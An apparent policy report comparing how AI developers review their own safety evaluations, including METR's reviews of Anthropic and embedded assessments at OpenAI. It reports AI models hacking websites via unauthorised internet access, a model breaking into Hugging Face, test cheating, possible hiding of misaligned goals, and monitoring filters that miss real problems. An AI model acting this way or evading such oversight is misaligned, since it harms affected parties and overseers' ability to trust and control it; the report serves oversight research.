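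The board and the LTBT normally receive the papers after the decision. But they must approve the report themselves if marginal risk is a major part of the case for going ahead, for example if Anthropic argues that its models add little to the danger from competitors' models. The choice of baseline matters most in this kind of argument, so it makes sense to involve more judges, although they will still be reading the comparison that the drafters chose.

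The RSO approves deployments, but also oversees the policy, makes sure it has enough resources, interprets it and proposes changes to it. These jobs conflict, because an RSO who finds a serious fault in a risk report has also found a fault in a process that the RSO runs. The trustees have less at stake, and they get regular briefings on training, evaluations and safeguards. Since April 2026 they have also been able to demand an outside review of a report. They had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to thezvi's commentary on it, *Anthropic Risk Report*.

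Anthropic also relies on its staff to notice errors. At least 200 employees receive the final report without redactions, and others with ordinary clearance receive a lightly redacted version. OpenAI's employees can request only a summary. An Anthropic evaluator who sees a wrong number can report it anonymously, and can report it to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). By then, though, the executives may already have approved the report.

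Anthropic (2026), a page that tracks changes to the policy, gives a rare look at the contents of an internal report. In October 2024 the company reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It said its internal Capability Report, a forerunner of the risk report, had disclosed these limitations, so at least some unflattering caveats reached the decision-makers. Anthropic judged that the risk of having seriously underestimated the model was low, but readers outside the company had no way to check.

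In the 2024 version of the policy, Anthropic also gave up on specifying tests in advance, explaining that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. A drug trial's interim analysis plan can list every table before anyone sees a result because the trial's questions stay much the same from start to finish. A developer that fixed its tests a year ahead would probably end up with tests that were easy for its new models. Without an earlier plan, though, the board can't check whether the report it receives departs from what was planned.

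### Decisions made between reports

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and doesn't time the reports to releases, so many launches happen between them. If a new model is significantly more capable than any Anthropic has already publicly analysed, the company must publish a separate analysis of its risks. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployments based on the company's risk assessments.

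The policy does not apply the four steps to these separate analyses, so it doesn't require colleagues to criticise them or the board to receive the criticism. Anthropic may do both in practice, but the most detailed written procedure applies to a periodic report, while the pressure to finish is probably greatest just before a launch.

A model can also do harm before its release, once employees start using it for real work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) discusses the company's review before internal deployment. According to thezvi, this review is much shorter than the one for a risk report and consists mostly of discussions among key stakeholders. Most or all of the evidence comes from earlier checkpoints. The report covers an unreleased model, Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic first deployed Model 2 only in parts of the company with better controls.

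Some of this is unavoidable, because nobody can study how a model behaves in daily use before people use it. A discussion also lets the judges question the evaluators directly, but it leaves less to check afterwards than a written report with written objections.

### A second team checks the argument

In 2025 Anthropic tried a more formal kind of internal criticism. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and concluded that it was very low but not fully negligible. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of the Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for ways Anthropic's safety methods could fail, then reviewed the report. METR also reviewed it, and Anthropic published both reviews with the report.

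The drafting team had to build an argument from the evidence, and the reviewing team had to judge whether the evidence supported it. In the invented hacking test, such a reviewer could object that 17.1% is too close to the threshold, but would learn about the 60 excluded attempts only from the draft or the logs.

The second team comes in later than a reporting statistician, who works before anyone has argued for a conclusion. But its members know the company, so they may know where to look for any missing evidence and whom to ask for it.

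The pilot was an easy test of the arrangement. Claude Opus 4, its main subject, had been on sale since May 2025, so a harsh review would not have delayed a launch. Anthropic (2025) also notes that the policy at the time did not require such a report, because Opus 4 had not crossed the relevant threshold. Anthropic stopped collecting evidence on 20 August and finished on 26 October, which gave everyone more than two months. A second team would find it much harder to stand by its criticisms with a release date a week away.

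Anthropic continued the internal reviews after the pilot. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February 2026 risk report, lists a draft internal review among its evidence. The current policy requires internal feedback but doesn't assign it to the Alignment Stress-Testing team or commit Anthropic to publishing it. It bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in Anthropic or family or romantic ties to its employees. It sets no such conditions for internal reviewers, and few employees could meet them.

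The misalignment chapter of the August 2026 report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. thezvi reports that Claude raised the concern that a company which knows how it will measure alignment may end up training its models to do well on the measurement. That is a substantial objection, and a model can read a 186-page report far faster than a person can. But Claude's review would be least reliable if the models were misaligned in a way that Anthropic had missed, which is when a review matters most. Its approval therefore shouldn't count for much, even though it can raise useful objections.

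### Who reads the logs at Anthropic?

Researchers at Anthropic read about 50 raw transcripts a week from the company's monitoring of its own employees' use of Claude, according to thezvi's summary of the August report. Claude models first scan a large share of the traffic, and a further stage filters out false alarms and condenses what is left. The filter cuts false alarms roughly 185-fold, but in two of the categories Anthropic tested, it also discarded most of the real problems.

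These records cover daily work, not evaluations, but a filter on evaluation logs could lose important cases in the same way. Anthropic knows how often its own filter loses such cases only because it measured the rate.

In 2026 Anthropic also discovered serious incidents in its evaluation logs that nobody had noticed. According to thezvi, models had open internet access that they were not supposed to have in 141,006 runs, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found this only in a retrospective review that it began after the events at OpenAI. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the company searched about 481 million transcripts and identified four cybersecurity evaluations, all built by the same outside partner, in which its models had reached the open internet.

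In a follow-up letter, the office of US congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected network logs from these test environments before the discovery, and who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing them. The office said that Anthropic's earlier reply had not addressed the question.

Giving the RSO or the board the right to open the logs would probably not have prevented this. They would have had no reason to open those files, and the people who wrote their reports didn't know about the problem either. Somebody needed the job of searching the logs for things the evaluators weren't looking for. The later search shows that such searching is technically possible on a very large scale, at least for someone who knows what to look for.

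Once Anthropic knew about the cybersecurity incidents, it cited them in its August report as a reason for raising its overall rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also retroactively changed its February rating to "low". The executives who approved the February report had therefore relied on a rating that the company now considers too low.

Anthropic plans to keep much better records. Its policy lists measures for when AI begins to dramatically accelerate AI research, including what the company calls an "eyes on everything" state. Anthropic would collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that departs from its published principles. If these included evaluation logs, reviewers could check a report against them. Anthropic promises to put noteworthy findings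 in its risk reports, but the policy doesn't specify which people may search the logs.

These plans have become more urgent. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. thezvi judged that in August the company was still not close to completing all the measures.

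Outside reviewers have sometimes depended on the report as much as the board does. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic has since announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), employee-like access for a METR team.

### Google DeepMind's councils

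Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds, test results that warn of a dangerous ability before a model fully has it. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework named three bodies that might approve the company's response when a model reaches a threshold: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It did not specify who prepares the papers these councils review.

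Google's technical reports on earlier Gemini models describe in more detail who runs the tests. The model's developers run their own evaluations during training. At important milestones, a group outside the development team runs separate "assurance evaluations". This group withholds its test questions from the developers and gives them only general findings. The Responsibility and Safety Council considers metrics from these evaluations when it decides whether to release a model.

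This separation is real, and it comes at an earlier stage than Anthropic's internal review. The developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen, and they don't grade their own final test. But the council considers metrics, so it still depends on the assurance group's choices about how to handle broken runs and refusals.

In 2026 Google changed its thresholds and moved its risk assessors within the company. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company added lower tiers, which it will track, beneath its main limits for misalignment and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The new tiers should make it harder for a model to approach a main limit without anyone discussing it.

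In August, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of roughly 90 people from DeepMind into its global affairs organisation. The team's work includes assessing Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026). Some people inside Google worried that the move would make the team less independent and less able to spot risks in new models.

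The move means the assessors no longer report to the people who build the models. Their new managers in global affairs handle lobbying and public policy, though, so they have their own reasons to care how a risk assessment will look to a government. The assessors may also hear less about how the models work. OpenAI moved its safety staff in the opposite direction in 2026, closer to research. At both companies, evaluators report to managers with an interest in the result.

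### Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 gives the deployment decision to the executives responsible for its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. They receive assessments of the model's abilities before and after Microsoft adds safeguards. They also receive a recommendation that argues for deployment, including why the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. As with OpenAI's Safeguards Report, the decision-makers start from a conclusion someone else has reached. Microsoft says its governance procedures also include independent internal audit and board oversight. Such an audit could check whether the executives received the required documents, but it would not necessarily test whether those documents described the logs fairly.

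In its February 2025 framework, Meta described a leadership team that considers the risk remaining after testing and safeguards. The team can ask for more tests or information, require further safeguards, or approve the release. The right to ask for information could cover logs, though Meta did not mention them.

xAI's framework of August 2025 relied more on fixed scores. For example, it set a limit of one dishonest answer in two on a test called MASK. A numerical limit leaves less room for argument about what counts as acceptable, but it makes the scoring rules more important. The company planned to give particular people responsibility for particular risks, and did not describe a review body. thezvi recalls Elon Musk saying that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. If so, xAI has no separate safety staff who could review its evaluators' results.

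### The developers compared

The table gives what each company has put in writing. Companies revise these documents often, so the dates matter.

| Developer and date of documents | Who produces the results | Who summarises them | Who judges | May the judge see logs? | Does a second internal team check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI's evaluators, sometimes with outside testers | Not stated | Safety Advisory Group advises; leadership decides | Not stated, but the group may review other relevant materials | Not stated; an independent expert's opinion is optional |
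| Anthropic, July 2026 | Internal experts, with outside testers as appropriate | The same internal experts | Chief executive and RSO; sometimes also the board and LTBT | Not stated | Yes, through internal feedback, but no team is named |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 and earlier | Developers during training; a separate group at milestones | Not stated | One or more councils | Not stated; one council reviews metrics | The separate group runs its own tests; a check on its write-up is not stated |
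| Microsoft, February 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Executives in charge of AI governance, or delegates | Not stated | Internal audit of governance procedures |
| Meta, February 2025 | Internal experts, with outsiders where appropriate | Not stated | A leadership team | Not stated, but the team may ask for more information | Not stated |
| xAI, August 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

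Where access is "Not stated", the company may still allow it. A chief executive who asks for a transcript will presumably get it, and some judges may routinely read logs. Companies wrote these frameworks mainly to explain their thresholds and safeguards to the public, so they had little reason to describe who can access which files.

A written right to see logs would still help. Without one, a judge has to ask for them as a favour, often from a colleague who is trying to meet a deadline, and the request can look like an accusation. If the rules said that judges receive a sample of logs with every report, they wouldn't have to explain why they wanted them.

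Vague commitments are common in other parts of these frameworks too. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. The governance criteria include having an executive risk officer and an internal audit function. The companies scored between 8% and 35% overall. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

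The study graded written commitments, so a company could have scored well without following its document, or badly despite good practice. Some of the documents have since changed, including Anthropic's, which was rewritten in February 2026. Anthropic now commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed its policy's main procedures. That review could confirm that the RSO received a risk report and the internal feedback before approving it, but it would not establish whether the report matched the logs, because it covers only procedure.

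## What happens when outsiders get the evidence behind a developer's report?

METR reviewed three of Anthropic's risk assessments between October 2025 and May 2026. Each time it accepted the company's main conclusion but also learned of something the report had left out or got wrong. It learned these things mostly by questioning Anthropic's staff, because the company gave it few evaluation records to read. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI went further and let METR read about 1,300 agent transcripts after a serious incident. In November, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would assess its work from the inside.

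### The 2025 sabotage pilot

METR began reviewing Anthropic's pilot sabotage report on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic gave a small METR team the draft. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists four kinds of internal material from Anthropic: the unredacted report, the draft review by its Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from its tests of the Claude 4 models' behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier ruling that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. Of these, the sample data was the most similar to evaluation logs. METR doesn't explain how Anthropic chose the sample, so readers can't tell how typical it was.

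Much of the other unpublished evidence came from what staff told METR. METR wrote an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its judgement would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or correct each one. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. Another was that the company knew of no special reason why the model's test results would be misleading. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

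METR also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had completed one interview, in which it found no substantial inconsistencies.

Anthropic first answered on the checklist that training had put negligible pressure on the model's visible reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model rewarded or penalised for what it writes in its reasoning may learn to make that reasoning look harmless, which makes it less informative to the people who read it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Only Anthropic could find the answer to METR's question, and a less careful company might not have looked.

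Anthropic also estimated how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, after allowing for better training methods, and used the estimate to help rule out a dramatic jump in ability. It explained its method to METR, but METR could not directly check the figures.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 was very low. It disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how much the behavioural tests could prove. METR thought Opus 4 might recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and that Anthropic had overstated its ability to rule this out.

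METR raised 6 significant and 17 minor issues in an earlier version of its review, and 3 significant and 9 minor ones in the published version. Anthropic had fixed some of the issues between the two versions, so the outside review improved the report before the public saw it.

### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. On 12 March, METR (2026) published two reviews of it. The first covered the 11 February version, and the second covered a revision that Anthropic sent on 3 March. Readers can compare the two to see what the outsiders' comments changed. The second review omits two significant and six minor issues that METR had listed in the first.

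METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists less direct evidence than the pilot review did. METR read the report, including its five redacted passages, and a draft of the Alignment Stress-Testing team's review. Anthropic's staff answered more than two dozen questions. METR mentions no sample of test data and no interviews this time.

In its own tests to measure time horizons, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had used different infrastructure and checks for the two models. It treated the cheating as a reason to doubt that Anthropic's tests had found every kind of misbehaviour.

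The staff's answers included caveats that even the unredacted report lacked. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power, but the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. Staff had then done a basic check of those tasks by hand, which removed most of METR's worry.

Anthropic also told METR about methodological problems in an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The model would probably do worse at the task than the company had reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults. That reaction is sensible, because a mistake that exaggerates a danger is still evidence of imperfect checking.

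The report was the main document in front of Anthropic's executives, and it didn't include these two points. The executives may have heard about the points in other ways, but one who relied on the report alone would have known less about them than METR did.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four supporting claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. It also said it would have been less confident overall if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence nobody has when deciding whether to release a model.

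### A survey of 16 employees

METR disagreed most sharply with Anthropic over the section on automated research in the February 2026 risk report, which also covered Opus 4.6. Anthropic argued there that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. Most of its autonomy tests had become too easy for the models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

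Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, an internal review of the section and some results from its monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) first objects that the lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero, so even 16 answers of "unlikely" would not show that the risk was very low.

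Five of the 16 participants at first gave higher answers than the rest. Three thought such a replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five, but not the other 11, to clarify what they had meant, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In correspondence with METR, the company disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR said it would be more accurate to report that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one had not answered directly.

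METR read the survey questions itself but had only Anthropic's summaries of the follow-up conversations. It saw no reason to think anyone had put strong pressure on the five people, but it thought people might give a more reassuring answer to a colleague's direct message than to a form. It also objected that Anthropic had told people, in the survey's title and opening line, that their answers would help the company rule the threshold in or out.

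On 8 May, METR (2026) accepted that the risk was very low but called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to show it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research. If METR had had only the report's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic.

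| Review | What METR inspected | What it took from staff | Anthropic's main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage pilot, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data, evidence for an earlier ruling | Checklist answers, further details on five subjects, one interview | Accepted |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage, March 2026 | Unredacted report, draft internal review | Answers to more than two dozen questions | Accepted, with doubts about some supporting claims |
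| Automated research, May 2026 | Internal review, survey questions, some monitoring results | Summaries of the follow-ups, other correspondence | Accepted, but on METR's own evidence |

Anthropic selected everything in the second column, and METR could not search the company's evaluation logs itself. METR's reviewers had even less to work with for the August 2026 report because they saw only the internal version.

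Anthropic also had some control over what METR could publish. It could veto publication of either 2026 review, though METR was free to tell people that a review was under way, which would have made a veto hard to hide. Apart from one minor point about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor, which METR reworded, Anthropic removed nothing. METR wants future agreements to let the developer redact material but not veto publication.

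### The Hugging Face investigation

After an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, outsiders investigated and got to read the logs. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no fee, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work.

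The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, and how they reasoned and worked together. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to fix the problem. The investigators could therefore find out what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had handled it well.

#### Who chose the transcripts

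For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the break-in. This selection was useful for reconstructing the attack, but was likely to miss agents that did related things without leaving those signs. The investigators described this limitation in a private report to OpenAI. For the third visit, the company used a much simpler search and selected 1,196 transcripts from any agent that had used the main message board on which the agents communicated. Together, the two sets contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts, all with the agents' raw reasoning (the unedited text that a model writes for itself as it works).

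The investigators also had a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, which they used to check whether the transcripts were complete. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. From the matches, they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

The outsiders had only the part of the board's storage area that agents used for messages. An OpenAI researcher helped them examine the rest, and they concluded that it didn't look like deliberate communication.

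Fisher and colleagues used a similar check in drug trials, where hospitals sent key forms to both the statistical centre and the sponsor's side. In both cases, somebody outside the company could compare two records of the same events. A reviewer who has only the transcripts a developer selected can't do this.

The extra material changed the findings. The investigators had assumed that a word in many of the messages referred to a phase of a joint project, but learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They significantly expanded and revised their report after each return visit.

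#### What they still could not check

OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved, so the investigators couldn't ask it questions or run new tests on it. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems, but they could request more data, which the company supplied several times. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to learn how the company had put the datasets together. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw nothing to suggest otherwise, although most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity.

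The investigators had the raw logs, but many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They depended heavily on its summaries, even though it was made by the company they were investigating. It wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

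OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public report to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They said the public report noted any other redaction that was important to their conclusions.

They also admitted that they didn't want to discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. METR took no payment, but it will need companies' cooperation again, which puts it in a similar position to a reporting statistician who hopes for another contract.

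OpenAI published its own account of the incident. The investigators had not seen it beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their scope, so they neither confirmed nor disputed it in their report.

### Pledges of employee-like access

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the kind of access that employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. (Zvi Mowshowitz is the commentator who writes as thezvi.)

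Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders need this kind of access because they have usually arrived too late. Until recently, outside testers often got only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so testing a finished model could not have caught it. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, and nobody can examine those procedures by testing the model alone.

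Apollo wants embedded assessors to try to verify or refute specific claims. *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four that a developer should be able to make confidently before it continues: that training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers, that strong tests find no tendency to do so, that the model never tried it during internal use, and that people would detect any reasoning about it.

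With this method, readers know exactly what the assessor was trying to establish. But an assessor who focuses on four claims could miss a problem that none of them covers. The statistical centre in the blood-substitute trial was valuable partly because it looked at everything it received.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these programmes may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

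Anthropic's pledge led to an agreement to give METR's team employee-like access, and METR has since published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessment covers Anthropic's use of AI to significantly speed up its model development, and it has worried people in the field about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own. In May, METR had criticised Anthropic for relying on a 16-person survey on much the same subject, but by early November it could publish its own assessment.

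Anthropic said in a filing on 10 November, days after METR's assessment, that it had met its threshold for AI dramatically accelerating research. The timing alone doesn't show that the assessment led to the filing.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its first phase of embedded assessments on 16 November 2026. Each of the four organisations has a different task.

| Assessor | Task | Access |
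|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flag, some researchers |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training by studying what happens inside a model | Model internals |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, including failures the company's own tests may have missed | Samples of checkpoints, training and evaluation runs, and monitoring records |
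| Transluce | Judge the scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | A handful of models, selected evaluations, many past transcripts, safety case documents |

METR has the most freedom to choose its evidence. OpenAI selected the training run, but within that run METR can set its own priorities, decide what to search for and design its own experiments. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports began with documents that Anthropic had selected.

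Goodfire's role is less like an auditor's, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months and will write two public reports (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

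Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule makes an employee's mistake less likely to end up in a public report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over which staff remarks become public.

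### Transluce's terms

Transluce's assessment bears most directly on whether summaries of evaluations can be trusted, because its subject is the evaluations themselves. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published on 13 November, the organisation set out its terms in detail:

- **Length:** six weeks on OpenAI's premises, starting in early December 2026.
- **Models:** a handful, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, with their raw reasoning.
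- **Records:** selected tests of how models behave after their main training, a large number of transcripts from past training and evaluation runs, and safety case documents.
- **Further access:** Transluce can ask for more at any time, and OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.
- **Money:** no fee. OpenAI pays for computing and supplies devices and workspace.
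- **Staff:** OpenAI must approve each person and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
- **Publication:** Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models.
- **Full findings:** the board's Safety and Security Committee receives the complete, unredacted version.

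Transluce will also document its working conditions using a published standard for evaluators, AEF-1.

With these transcripts, Transluce could recount a test's results under different rules or look for signs that a model knew it was in a test, which an ordinary reader of a system card can't do. If it found that OpenAI's evaluators had excluded too many runs, it could tell the committee even if OpenAI redacted the supporting evidence from the public report. How much it can learn will depend on who selects the transcripts. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators learned what a selection had missed only after asking how OpenAI had made it.

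#### The committee's copy and a trial's closed report

Sending the full findings to the committee is the part of the agreement most like a trial's closed report. In both, an outsider gives the people responsible for oversight a fuller version than the public or most of the company receives. If OpenAI's contact person and executives don't resolve a disagreement about access or redactions, Transluce can also raise it directly with the committee.

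The committee also has more power behind it than a drug trial's monitoring committee, because the full board can reverse the leadership's decisions.

The biggest difference is timing. A monitoring committee gets its closed report about a week before it meets to decide whether to recommend continuing the trial. Transluce's report will arrive when the pilot ends, and the terms don't tie the report to a release or any other decision. The Safety Advisory Group isn't a named recipient.

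OpenAI also knows more about Transluce's work than a drug company should know about a closed report. It approves Transluce's staff, decides on their requests for evidence and reads the report before publication. This matters less than it would in a trial, because OpenAI already has its own test results, so there is nothing to keep blind. A change to the committee's copy would matter. Under the terms, the committee must receive the complete version, which should prevent OpenAI's managers from editing it, but the terms don't specify whether Transluce delivers it directly.

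A monitoring committee can also ask its statistician for another analysis. OpenAI's committee could presumably ask Transluce for one, but Transluce might need more access to do it, and OpenAI would decide whether to grant that access.

The committee's own independence is a separate issue. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website critical of OpenAI, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Most of the people who appoint and supervise the committee therefore also have duties to the company's investors.

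### Is it employee-level access?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Critics think the same is true of the whole programme and that OpenAI has broken Altman's promise.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She thinks talking to employees is important because outsiders learn from it what they are missing. Apollo's assessors can talk freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve the company before the conversation becomes substantive. This would discourage an employee who wanted to report quietly that a summary was misleading.

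Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident, and one of three safety employees whom OpenAI fired before it announced the programme. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors get real employee-level access, and that hiring them to do a specific job isn't enough. In his view, OpenAI was quietly retreating from Altman's promise. He knows such an investigation first-hand, but he also has a dispute with the company.

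OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The assessors defend the programme mainly as a start. Transluce calls its pilot a first step, and Transluce and Apollo both stress that they can publish the limits on their work. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. In September it argued that meaningful testing needs access equivalent to an employee's, but in November it accepted less, so its reputation depends partly on how candidly it reports the limits on its work. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks all four assessors are good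 choices, but he agrees with the critics that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

The Hugging Face investigation gives both sides some support. OpenAI supplied the wider set of transcripts after the investigators documented the problems with the first set, so documenting problems can lead to better access. But the investigators understood those problems partly because they could question the researchers who had prepared the data. Assessors who can't do this may not know what to request, and a published list of refusals won't include evidence they never requested.

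Outsiders checking an evaluation summary would probably gain more from being able to draw any transcript from the full set than from access to Slack. METR's terms come fairly close to allowing this for one training run. Transluce's permission covers "a large number" of transcripts, and it will have to find out how OpenAI chose them. Transluce plans a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not yet agreed on the details.

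## Do laws or standards require the separation?

None of the main AI laws and standards in Europe and the United States requires an independent analyst between a developer's evaluators and its review body. The European Union's code of practice comes closest. It keeps the executive in charge of risk assessment out of research and product development, calls for outside evaluators, and gives the regulator a small random sample of evaluation logs. US state laws mostly require developers to publish and follow their own procedures, and the first state requirement for an outside audit doesn't start until 2028.

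### Four roles in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks or people losing control of a model. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how they can do so and divides responsibility among four roles.

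| Role | Who would hold it | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Heads of research or product | Manage the risks from the models they build or sell |
| Support and monitoring | A chief risk officer or similar executive | Monitor how the owners manage risk, and conduct risk assessments |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit, with outside help as appropriate | Tell the board, or a similar independent body, whether the procedures are adequate |
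| Oversight | A board committee or independent council | Oversee the whole process |

Under the assignments of responsibility described in the Code, the executive responsible for monitoring must not also run research or product development. Google's transfer of its Gemini risk assessors to global affairs fits this rule, because that department doesn't build models. The reported structure at OpenAI fits less well, since the head of safety systems answers to an executive responsible for both research and safety, but OpenAI may have given the monitoring role to someone else. The Code treats these assignments as one sufficient way to comply, so a company can choose another.

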